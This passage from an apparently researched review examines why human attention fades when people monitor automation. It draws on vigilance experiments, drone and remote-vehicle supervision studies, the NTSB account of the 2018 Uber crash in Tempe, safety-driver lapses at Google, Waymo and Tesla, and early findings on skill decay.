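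In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected that many of these losses in sensitivity might be an artefact of very low false-alarm rates. They had people watch for words that named four-legged animals, and showed one group some names of other animals as tempting wrong answers. When they compared responses to the targets and the other animal names alone, they found that people had become more cautious but no less sensitive. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) defended the older view in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*. Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson's group left out much of the literature, and think it unwarranted to rule out sensitivity loss in every kind of watch.

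In a newer method, which does not rely on false alarms alone, experimenters vary signal strength, for example the gap between two dots, and plot how often people report a target at each strength. A sideways shift of the whole curve means a change in criterion, and a flatter slope means lower sensitivity. If people sometimes fail to report even the most obvious targets, the top of the curve stays below 100%. The shortfall measures lapses, moments when the person was not processing the display at all.

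*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) compared the first and last parts of a watch in 99 young adults and found more lapses, more caution and lower sensitivity in the last part. An online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, 2021), found decisive evidence for more lapses and strong evidence for more caution, but very weak evidence for lower sensitivity. The largest of these experiments, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley, Gyles and colleagues, 2026), tested 356 people with noisy images at 40 a minute, conditions meant to encourage a loss of sensitivity, and found decisive evidence against such a loss. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported a loss of sensitivity, and traced that result to a badly specified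 statistical model.

The evidence now favours caution and lapses as the usual causes of the decline in performance during a watch. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view of the criterion using a different task in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. But *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reports a large fall in sensitivity (*d′*) over an 18-minute task, and a smaller one when people got regular feedback. That study used the traditional calculation, which can make lapses look like lost sensitivity. A company should still test its own displays, because no laboratory task closely resembles a wall of robot video.

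### Why attention might fail

The oldest of the main current explanations is that attention draws on a limited supply of mental resources, which a watch uses up faster than the person can restore them. This fits the finding that harder tasks often produce steeper declines, and it fits the strain people report. The National Research Council chapter describes workload ratings near the top of the scale for tasks that look trivial, and a 40-minute watch in which reported fatigue rose by 120%. But nobody has said clearly what the resource is. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) notes that the brain's total energy use hardly changes between rest and a demanding task. If the theory is right, rest and easier monitoring, with fewer feeds and clearer signals, should help.

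Underload theories, unlike the resource theory, attribute the decline in attention to having too little to do. People get bored, their responses become automatic and their minds wander. The remedy would be to give the operator something useful to do, nearly the reverse of what the resource theory implies. People do report more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which a more varied or engaging task improved performance. But making a task harder often worsens the decline, so underload cannot be the whole explanation. Some researchers have tried to reconcile the two theories by proposing that an intermediate load is best. One experiment found no decline at an intermediate load and marked declines at higher and lower loads, but the pattern has not always reappeared.

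Opportunity-cost theories treat inattention as a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. On this view, people keep weighing the value of watching against the value of thinking about something else, and their attention drifts when nothing happens on the screen. The best evidence comes from rewards. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016) reports that the prospect of money can reduce the decline in attention, which would be hard to explain if people had used up a mental resource. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, point to two further studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind-wandering and the decline. However, Hemmerich and colleagues cite work in which a reward during the watch helped only briefly. The theory is also hard to test, because researchers can't observe how much a person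 values daydreaming and can explain almost any lapse afterwards by saying that the value must have been high. A manager who accepts the theory would make good monitoring worth more to the operator, through pay, recognition or more interesting work.

Thomson and colleagues' resource-control theory holds that the total supply of attention stays constant. According to the theory, the mind wanders by default, and the control needed to keep attention on the task weakens with time. Luna and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, found that people's control over distraction declined during a watch, as did their detection of targets. The link between the two declines was fairly small, and another study found no decline in control. The theory doesn't explain why control would weaken. Gartenberg and colleagues describe control as running out,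 which brings back the idea of depletion that the theory was meant to avoid. If the theory is right, outside prompts that return attention to the task should help, as Mackworth's telephone call did.

The main weakness of lapses as an explanation is that any of these processes could cause them. The curves from McCarley's group show that people sometimes stop processing the display, but not why. Whatever the cause, an operator in a lapse will miss an obvious problem as well as a subtle one, so a sharper picture won't help much. A warning that persists until somebody acknowledges it is more likely to outlast the lapse.

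These accounts don't exclude one another. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people detect targets while doing a driving-like tracking task for about 12 minutes. Different measures declined at different times, and the researchers needed a mixture of overload, underload and opportunity cost to explain the declines. Lupiáñez and colleagues likewise conclude that no single theory explains all the evidence. Testing countermeasures is therefore a more reliable way for an operation to choose them than relying on theory.

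### Hancock's objection

Peter Hancock, a human-factors researcher, argues that laboratory experiments largely create the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during a watch. He calls it iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. In his view, experimenters make people watch something dull that they would never choose to watch, with no consequences for failing, and then measure the decline in their attention. He attributes that decline more to badly designed tasks than to a limit of human attention.

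Some evidence supports him. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading that found no loss of sensitivity over time, and they suggest that high stakes may explain it. Readers of medical images also have something to examine in each picture and can often set their own pace, which helps in laboratory tasks too. High stakes alone don't seem to be enough to prevent a decline, though, since Mackworth's research began with wartime radar crews whose misses left submarines free to attack ships.

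In reply to Hancock, Hemmerich and colleagues point out that many jobs require long monitoring, and that studies of automated driving and military surveillance have found similar declines. Research on people supervising automation is better evidence about robot fleets than clock-watching experiments are. Even if Hancock is right about the cause, remote operators keeping a dull watch are still susceptible, because the employer, like the experimenter, decides what they must watch, for how long and at what pace. Hancock's argument is therefore a reason to redesign the job.

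## Checking the laboratory result against long supervision of automation

Hancock's objection is weaker if attention also fades when people supervise machines doing realistic work. Researchers have tested this with simulated cockpits, automated cars, drones and small fleets of driverless vehicles. They usually found some decline, but its timing varied widely. In the longest and quietest sessions, a few people did very well while concentrating less than half the time.

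### Missing the failures of a machine that usually works

People who oversee a reliable machine may stop checking it properly, which researchers call complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence of how this affects performance. Forty people ran a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some, the automation always caught the same share of malfunctions, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant automation were detecting far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied.

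*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), an earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues from the same group, gives more detail on an experiment of this kind with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, in which a gauge drifted off centre, and people had ten seconds to catch one that the automation had missed. In the constant group, the automation missed two malfunctions per block for half the people and seven for the other half. In the varying group, it alternated between these two rates. The varying group was soon catching over 80% of the missed malfunctions, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. Detection within the constant group did not differ significantly between the two rates, so within this range people's checking depended much more on whether the reliability changed than on how high it was.

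The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, so the participants had to deal with every malfunction themselves. The constant group improved but still did worse than the varying group.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well at every level of reliability. Participants with other work had probably shifted their attention to the tasks that nobody else would do, which the 1992 instructions had told them to focus on. A remote operator who writes up one incident while watching for the next is in a similar position. The monitoring-only result is less reassuring about operators who do nothing but watch, because half an hour is much shorter than a shift.

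Automation that misses at least one malfunction in eight is also far less reliable than anything a company would put on the road. Two later experiments came closer to real conditions. People again flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays, and the experiments tested, among other things, whether they would notice a single automation failure in three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which got worse as they gained experience with the system.

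### Forty minutes in an automated car

A person in a partly automated car may have nothing to do except watch. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes an experiment in which people watched for road hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. Their detection rate fell steeply and their responses slowed. They also found the task demanding and stressful.

A follow-up with 60 licensed drivers, who took part for course credit, tested whether drivers missed hazards because they had too much to do or too little. The simulated car drove itself at 60 mph along a straight, foggy road and passed a stopped car every two seconds or every four. About one stopped car in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and drivers had to press a button when they saw one. Each was visible for about a third of a second. Drivers caught fewer hazards when the stopped cars came more often,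 and when they couldn't predict which side of the road the next one would be on. This points to overload, since underloaded drivers should have done better with more to do.

Detection dropped between the first and second ten-minute periods and then levelled off, much as it did in Mackworth's experiment. But false alarms fell too, which suggests that the drivers had become more cautious about reporting hazards. The practice drive may have contributed, because 10% of its stopped cars were dangerous, nearly twice the share in the main drive. Drivers may therefore have started out expecting too many hazards and then adjusted.

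Participants in the experiment judged 15 to 30 parked cars a minute from a glimpse of each, which remote operators don't have to do. In this respect, the experiment resembles Mackworth's clock more than it resembles supervising a robot. Many other driving experiments differ greatly from the clock. *From Mackworth's clock to the open road* (Cabrall, Happee and de Winter, 2016) compared 69 tasks from research on driver vigilance with 18 features of the classic experiments, such as rare signals among frequent non-signals. Tasks that formed part of normal driving had 36% of these features on average, and the publications didn't give enough information to judge another 46% of the features. Only 21% of these tasks had a published signal rate, which anyone applying the results to a fleet needs first.

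### Two hours with four drones

In a longer experiment, 131 psychology students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. The drones flew their own routes, and about twice a minute something needed the student's attention. The most important job was to check the automation's recommendations on two kinds of image, 60 of each. The easy kind required counting green diamonds among other shapes, and the hard kind required telling enemy tanks from friendly ones that differed slightly in size and gun length. The recommendations were right 60% of the time for one group and about 87% for the other.

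Accuracy on the diamonds was unsteady in the first hour but mostly held up in the second. On the tanks, students with the less reliable automation did fairly well for 45 minutes, got worse over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. At the lowest point, the drop had an effect size of about 2, on a scale where 0.8 counts as large. Students with the more reliable automation had a smaller drop, mainly between 60 and 90 minutes.

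The decline therefore began later than in most laboratory watches, where it is usually complete within 35 minutes. Switching between tasks may have delayed it. Performance probably recovered late in the session because the students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. If so, they could still do the job properly when they made an effort. But each 15-minute period contained only seven to nine images of each kind, so a few difficult ones could have caused some of the rises and falls in performance.

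The students also let more images expire unexamined after the first 45 minutes. On the tank task, they agreed with the automation less over time. The researchers had expected the opposite, that tired people would let the machine decide. Weighing up a recommendation may have become an extra task, which the students dropped to save effort. A tired operator who has to approve a robot's plans might likewise ignore a good proposal, as well as accept a bad one without checking it.

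The students rated their workload at about 36 out of 100. Their engagement fell sharply but their distress did not rise, so they seem to have been more bored than strained. By contrast, people found the 40-minute drives stressful. A company could start by asking its operators whether they are bored or stressed.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

The closest experiment to a quiet shift is an MIT thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010). Hart tested people three at a time in a mock control room and got complete data from 30 of them. Each person supervised four unmanned vehicles for four hours in a mostly automated search-and-destroy mission. One new target became available each hour, and the software prompted the person to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants could use their phones, read, eat, browse the internet on a second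 screen or talk to one another.

The mission required operators to act only 1.9% of the time, but they were busy 11.4% of the time because they ordered extra searches and revised plans that didn't need it. The interval between prompts made no significant difference to how long they were busy. Busier operators tended to find and destroy targets sooner, but their vehicles were worse at tracking targets already found, which the automation did best when left alone. A bored operator who looks for something to do may therefore interfere with a robot that doesn't need help.

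Video recordings showed that people gave the mission their full attention 34% of the time. They watched it while doing something else, such as eating or stretching, for another 22%, and paid it no attention for the remaining 44%. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off.

The best performer concentrated for 75% of the time and was distracted for 12%. The man who came second was distracted for 37% of his session but scored almost as well. He spent much of it in a political argument with his back to the screen, turning round to check on his vehicles about 42 times an hour. Two others in the top eight were distracted for about 70% of the time. The woman he was arguing with turned to a project on her own laptop whenever he checked his screen, and she didn't make the top eight.

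*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013), which appears to describe the same experiment, concluded that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reported that operators performed better with a little distraction, but the evidence does not support that claim. The researchers did not assign anyone to be distracted, and the people who did best at destroying hostile targets were distracted less on average (41% of the time) than those who did worst (56%).

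The runner-up's method also suited this mission. His vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, so checking them every minute and a half was usually enough. Checks that far apart would be far too late for a delivery robot rolling towards a kerb. The method is hard to rely on, because five of the 30 participants destroyed neither of their two hostile targets in four hours. Hart compared these results with those from a busier ten-minute version of the task and found that the quiet mission had produced both the best and the worst scores.

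Mastracchio and colleagues also report that reaction times to events generated by the system generally became shorter over the four hours, even though attention declined. Practice may explain some of this, but the system also announced these events, for example with a blinking button, so people could respond quickly without having watched closely. This is modest evidence in favour of having robots ask for help.

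How distracted operators get may depend heavily on who they are. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues gave a very similar mission to nine MIT students, who each did two four-hour sessions. The students were distracted for only 12% of the time and gave their full attention for 64%. Most scored low on a boredom-proneness questionnaire, and each earned $400, compared with $125 for the single session in Hart's experiment. The researchers also tested chimes meant to draw attention back to the screen. The chimes did not help on average, and they confused some students who were already paying attention.

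Even these students concentrated less in their second session than in their first, and several said they now knew the system and didn't need to watch it so much. Neither experiment can show what happens after a hundred shifts. A company should therefore find out what its own experienced operators do on a quiet night rather than plan around 44% or 12%.

### Watching three to nine cars

*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) describes the most direct test of remote monitoring, an experiment at Coventry University in which 24 people watched simulated automated vehicles in a suburban setting. Their only task was to decide which vehicles needed help and pass those to a separate remote operator. Each person watched three, five, seven and nine vehicles in separate 15-minute trials.

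Participants monitored best with five to seven vehicles, and could handle nine for a while without a significant loss of performance. With only three, they often thought a vehicle needed help when it didn't. A light load therefore led to unnecessary intervention, whereas the drone students with too little to do had let tasks expire. Coventry University's press release *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) recommends five vehicles and states that performance dropped considerably at nine. The paper's own summary doesn't support the claim about nine vehicles. The release also reports an average response time of 13 seconds.

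Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, looked more closely at why people in this experiment intervened. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely they were to call for help. Over half of the unnecessary calls came while passengers were getting in or out. This could take 45 seconds, and people could not follow it from the forward-facing camera.

The vehicle's message had the strongest influence on whether people sent help. They sent it 92% of the time when a vehicle requested it, and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it didn't. The 94% figure includes harmless stops as well as stuck vehicles that hadn't requested help, so it doesn't show how many of those stuck vehicles people missed. Catching them is the main reason to pay someone to watch. If monitors' decisions mostly follow whether the vehicle requested help, monitoring may add little to the requests themselves.

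The screen could also make people too relaxed. The border of a vehicle's video normally turned amber after the vehicle had stood still for ten seconds. When the researchers left this signal out, people intervened more often, both when the vehicle needed help and when it didn't. Bogg and Birrell think the amber border had reassured people that the vehicle had detected that it had stopped.

This experiment gives a manager some evidence of how many vehicles a fresh person can watch, but it can't show how many the same person could watch in the sixth hour, because nobody watched a given number of vehicles for more than 15 minutes.

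### Failures come far more often in experiments

All these experiments presented failures or other signals much more often than a working fleet would. The hourly rates below follow from the experiments' designs.

| Experiment | Longest session | Events that needed the person, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cockpit simulation with constant automation (1992) | 30 minutes | 12 or 42 missed malfunctions |
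| Automated drive, follow-up | 40 minutes | 48 or 96 hazards |
| Four drones | 2 hours | 8 or 24 wrong recommendations |
| Four unmanned vehicles (Hart) | 4 hours | 1 new target and 2 to 6 planning prompts, besides messages |
| Three to nine cars | 15 minutes | 18 to 54 possible calls for help |

Suppose an operator watches five robots, each of which fails silently once every 1,000 operating hours. The operator would meet one failure every 200 hours, or once in 25 eight-hour shifts. By contrast, a person watching five cars in the Coventry experiment had to consider calling for help about every two minutes.

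Researchers need frequent failures because they can't calculate a detection rate from one a month. This frequency probably makes people look better at catching failures than they would be in service, since people miss more targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a watch. Frequent failures also remind participants that the machine makes mistakes. But most of the participants were students or other people new to the job, with at most an hour or two of training. An experienced operator may recognise trouble sooner, and may also care more about a real passenger than a student does about a simulated tank. A manager can't calculate the net effect of these differences, so the results are more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it will.

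The experiments answer part of Hancock's objection, because attention declined in several tasks that were much more varied than watching a clock. They also support his view that the design of the job matters. Attention declined within 20 minutes in the foggy drive but only after 45 minutes in the drone students' hard task. In an earlier drone experiment, the decline disappeared when people could use a mouse to destroy each threat they detected, instead of just reporting it.

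### Waiting for a request and starting cold

Operators who step in only on request are spared long periods of monitoring, but they have to stop another task, or become alert again after a dull hour, and then understand a situation that is already under way. The 13-second average from Coventry doesn't include the time this takes, because people there had been watching the vehicles all along.

None of the supervision experiments above measured a long wait followed by an unfamiliar scene. Hart's experiment comes closest, because people often had their backs to the screen when a prompt arrived. But they had been running the same mission for hours and knew roughly where their vehicles were, whereas an on-request operator may never have seen the street before.

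In a doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) tested how well people understood videos of driving situations. Adding a rear-view camera made their understanding worse. In another experiment, people made faster and more accurate choices when they watched 360-degree video through a headset instead of on a screen. These results suggest that a company should test the view an operator gets when opening a request, rather than assume that more cameras will help. They don't show whether an hour of waiting makes the operator's first decision slower or worse.

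Filling this gap with findings about people inside vehicles would also be risky. In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of research on remote operation, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) argue that the remote job is fundamentally different because the operator has to cope with network delay and divided attention. They criticise commercial plans that treat a remote operator as a simple replacement for a safety driver. Some of these plans would have one person supervise more than 30 vehicles.

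A company with on-request support can collect some of the missing evidence itself. Its logs should include how long each operator had been idle before a request, how long the first decision took and whether that decision was right. The company could compare requests that followed an hour of waiting with similar ones that came a few minutes after the previous request. The requests would have to be similar because long waits are probably most common at night, when the scenes are darker and the operators are sleepier.

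## Attention lapses among safety operators in self-driving test fleets

Most people in those experiments were students who supervised a machine for a few hours, whereas self-driving test fleets pay people to do it for months. A safety operator sits inside a test vehicle, watches its automation and must take over when it errs, so the job resembles remote monitoring more than on-request support. Companies publish little about how attentive their operators are, so much of the evidence comes from crashes. Federal investigators reconstructed one of these crashes almost second by second.

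### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the fullest account. The NTSB investigates causes and does not assign legal fault. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes before the crash. The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting out, and it was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

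| Seconds before impact | Car and software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and discards her earlier positions at each switch | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about this point |
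| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the software starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car needed about 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop from 44 mph, so even if the operator had braked the instant the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would not have stopped in time. The operator had to spot the pedestrian earlier than that. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start responding.

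Uber had chosen to rely on the operator in this way. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so the software paused for a second to let the operator take over, without alerting her to the pause. Uber also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17.

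A camera inside the car recorded where the operator looked. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

The operator's lapse differs from the decline that Mackworth measured, because she set up the phone before she started rather than watching closely at first and then fading. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode since her training, which gave her time to grow complacent. But investigators found no sign that Uber had ever reviewed earlier video of her, so it isn't clear whether the habit developed over those months or was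 there from the start.

Earlier in the same trip, the software announced that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. One example proves little, but a badly distracted operator did respond when the software alerted her.

### One operator and unwatched cameras

When this operator began her training, Uber had one person in each car watch the road from the driver's seat and another log events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, after fitting a tablet that made the logging simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet. Working beside a colleague also reminds an operator what the job is and makes her less likely to watch television.

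Uber's supervisors rarely looked at the camera footage. They mostly checked it after somebody reported a possible violation, and they kept no record of checks that found nothing. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. We can't calculate a violation rate without knowing how many operators Uber checked, but the 18 cases were a clear warning that the problem went beyond one person. The footage could also have shown whether operators kept their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, which Uber required partly to keep them vigilant.

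The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to the company's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

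Uber stopped road testing the next day. It resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in that seat to four hours a shift, with a required break after two. Previously, operators could drive for four and a half hours before they had to stop. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause.

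### Lapses at Google, Waymo and Tesla

In autumn 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to staff volunteers for the freeway part of their commute. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) reports that the volunteers signed a promise to pay attention at all times and knew a camera was recording them, but one still turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. According to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, Google had also warned that anyone who broke the rules would lose the car. CleanTechnica (2017) reports that videos from 2013 showed people asleep, staring at their phones or putting on makeup at up to 56 mph.

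These volunteers' lapses appeared within weeks, despite the cameras, and helped persuade Google to aim for cars that would never need a person to take over. The volunteers were commuters, and professional operators might do better.

Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June* (2018) reports, citing unnamed sources, that a Waymo test driver appeared to doze off after about an hour on a California freeway. The driver's foot on the accelerator turned off the self-driving software. The driver did not respond to the warnings, and the car hit the median, but nobody was hurt. The software had apparently been working until then, so the driver caused the crash. TaxiPoint's *Waymo's autonomous vehicle crashed after it's human backup driver fell asleep* (2018) reports that the missed warnings included a bell, and that Waymo then put two safety drivers in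 its cars for night tests.

An alert operator can also make a mistake. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a test driver who saw a car on the left move suddenly towards the lane, took control and swerved right, hitting and injuring a passing motorcyclist. Waymo's simulation showed that its software had been tracking both vehicles and would have slowed down and stayed in the lane. Waymo was judging its own product, but the driver clearly had too little time to check what was on the right.

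The clearest recent lapse involved a safety operator in the driver's seat of a Tesla robotaxi in San Francisco. Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi ‘safety driver’ caught sleeping on video* (2025) reports a passenger's account that the operator fell asleep at least three times in one ride, and that the car's attention alarm woke him each time. More than a week after reporting it to Tesla, the passenger had not heard back. Another rider described a similar experience, probably with the same operator.

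In Austin, Tesla put its monitors in the front passenger seat with a switch to stop the car. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gives the number of crashes, but that number alone can't show whether a monitor's inattention contributed to any of them.

### Rested operators who did not look

Crashes and viral videos don't show what ordinary shifts are like. Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, studied all eight safety operators of a small shuttle service in Linköping, Sweden. The shuttles ran at about 13 km/h on a 3.7-kilometre route through a university campus and a nearby suburb.

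In the first part of the study, the operators wore eye-tracking glasses for about an hour near the start of an afternoon shift and another hour near the end, with a break in between. Every five minutes they rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9. The ratings were mostly low and rose by roughly one point over an hour of driving, but they were not significantly higher in the last hour of the shift than in the first. This suggests that the break helped, although the operators' blinks were slightly longer in the last hour, which can be a sign of fatigue.

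The researchers had also decided in advance which directions an operator needed to check at six places on the route, such as junctions where the shuttle had to give way. The operators usually looked ahead, but they failed to look left in 21% of the cases where they needed to, right in 38% and behind in 58%. They looked at their phones about 3% of the time, rising to around 10% at one bus stop, which suggests they picked a moment when they thought they could spare the attention.

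These omissions were about as common in the first hour as in the last, so tiredness from the shift probably doesn't explain them. The shuttles had been running for over a year at the time of the study, and the operators may have learned to rely on them to monitor the sides and rear. The operators may also have seen more than the glasses recorded, since eye tracking misses peripheral vision. The researchers did not track the same people driving an ordinary bus, so how much automation contributed to the omissions is unclear.

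The second part followed the service's operators, one of whom had been replaced since the first part, for two months in 2023. About 27% of recorded sleep periods were shorter than six hours, but only about 1% of ratings before or after a shift reached 7, the level for "sleepy". Operators didn't rate their sleepiness during these shifts, but a model based on sleep, time of day and hours worked estimated that it passed 7 at some point in about 4% of them. Ahlström and colleagues call their results a best case, because the employer had picked healthy, dedicated bus drivers and scheduled them well. That makes the missed glances more worrying, since sleep checks would have cleared almost all of these people for work.

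### Countermeasures without results

Test fleets have tried many remedies, but no published comparison seems to show how much any of them improved attention. The NTSB wrote only that adding a second operator and new cameras began to address Uber's weaknesses. Uber also changed its speed, route, training and software at about the same time, so a clean record afterwards could not have shown which change mattered.

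The strongest general argument is for a second operator, because the pair can watch each other as well as the road. But this doubles the labour cost, so companies keep wanting to drop the second operator. Uber trained its new pairs to communicate during autonomous driving. Spoken commentary, in which the driver describes hazards aloud, would go further, because a partner could notice when the driver goes quiet. However, the driver might learn to keep talking without really looking, much as the operators Bainbridge described could write down numbers without noticing them.

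Cameras alone have a poor record. Google's volunteers and Uber's operator knew about the cameras and still stopped paying attention. A camera linked to an immediate alarm is more promising, but Tesla's driver fell asleep again after the alarm woke him, and apparently nobody took him off the road. Such a system also needs someone who will end the shift when a driver falls asleep.

Uber's short, slow loop would have made a mistake less harmful, but it would not necessarily have made operators more attentive, because driving round the same mile all day is very monotonous. The evidence for rotating operators between jobs is slightly better. The Swedish operators spent 40% of their working days driving city buses or trams, could take short breaks when they needed them, and were rarely sleepy, but there was no comparison group without these arrangements.

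As of March 2024, the *Autonomous Vehicle Test Driver Training Program* in the California Code of Regulations required companies to teach test drivers the system's limits and how to recover from hazardous situations, but not to check that the drivers were paying attention.

### What millions of uneventful miles prove

A fair objection to all these cases is that they are famous because they went badly. Waymo had driven over 10 million test miles by late 2018, and Waymo (2020) reported a total of over 20 million on public roads. IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, cautions that high-profile crashes may not be representative and notes that no national rule requires companies to report their mileage. Without those figures, nobody can calculate an industry-wide crash rate.

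Safety operators also catch software errors. Fortune (2016) reports ten cases in which Google's software would have been at fault, which implies that the test drivers stepped in. Google's full list also includes some incidents that other drivers would have caused. Even so, it had only five incidents from 370,000 miles in 2015, or one every 74,000 miles.

That rarity also makes a clean record weak evidence of attention. The Tempe operator made 73 trips round an 11.2-mile route, about 818 miles in total. If Uber's software had needed rescuing as rarely as Google's, she would have had about a 1% chance of meeting even one such incident over that distance. Uber's software may well have needed help more often, but an operator could still watch television for months without a crash. The Tempe operator had no reprimands, and Uber gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Most uneventful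 miles are uneventful because the software did not need help, so managers have to check directly whether operators are watching.

### From the driver's seat to a remote desk

Overtrust, unwatched footage and pressure to cut staff can all occur in a remote operations centre. Supervision should be easier there because a manager can walk round the room. But Tesla's sleeping driver was discovered because a passenger was sitting behind him, and a remote operator working alone on a night shift has nobody nearby to notice a lapse.

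Supervising a car remotely is physically very different from sitting in it. A person in the car feels it brake late or drift, hears what is happening outside and can look through any window, but can also get hurt. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres in Waymo and Zoox cars have injured test drivers, some of whom needed months off work. A remote operator doesn't feel these jolts or fear being hurt by them. Fear did not keep some test drivers attentive even at freeway speed, but removing it is unlikely to help.

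Tesla has tried an arrangement between onboard and remote monitoring. The Drive (2026) reports that some Tesla robotaxis in Austin ran without a monitor inside while monitors followed in another car. These monitors could still see the street directly but could not feel the robotaxi's movements.

Remote operators also have less time to react. Motional's round-trip network delay of 380 milliseconds would have used up a tenth to a fifth of the two to four seconds that an attentive driver had in Tempe. On-request support would have done no better, because Uber's software tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds before it detected an emergency, and nothing would have triggered a request until then. At 45 mph, the vehicle itself has to prevent that kind of collision.

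## Estimating how fast unused skills decay

An alert operator can still fail if the task calls for something they have not done for months. Skill decay is the loss of a trained ability over a period without use, and psychologists have measured it for more than a century. In a study published in 1906, a researcher named Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and retrained for 11 days. Experiments like this found that people had lost some of their skill but relearned it much faster than they had first learned it.

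Fast relearning does little for an operator who has to get the first attempt right, unless the company can arrange practice before the skill is needed.

### Average losses over weeks and months

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool many studies. They report skill loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. Someone who is average at the end of training and then loses one standard deviation scores at the 16th percentile of freshly trained people.

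The best-known meta-analysis, by Arthur and colleagues (1998), used 189 results from 53 articles. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated their approach with studies from the same period but included only skills that involve physical movement. The table gives the average loss in standard deviations, with the number of results in brackets.

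| Time without use | All skills (1998) | Accuracy of physical skills (2023 repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 1.01 (89), excluding same-day tests | 0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
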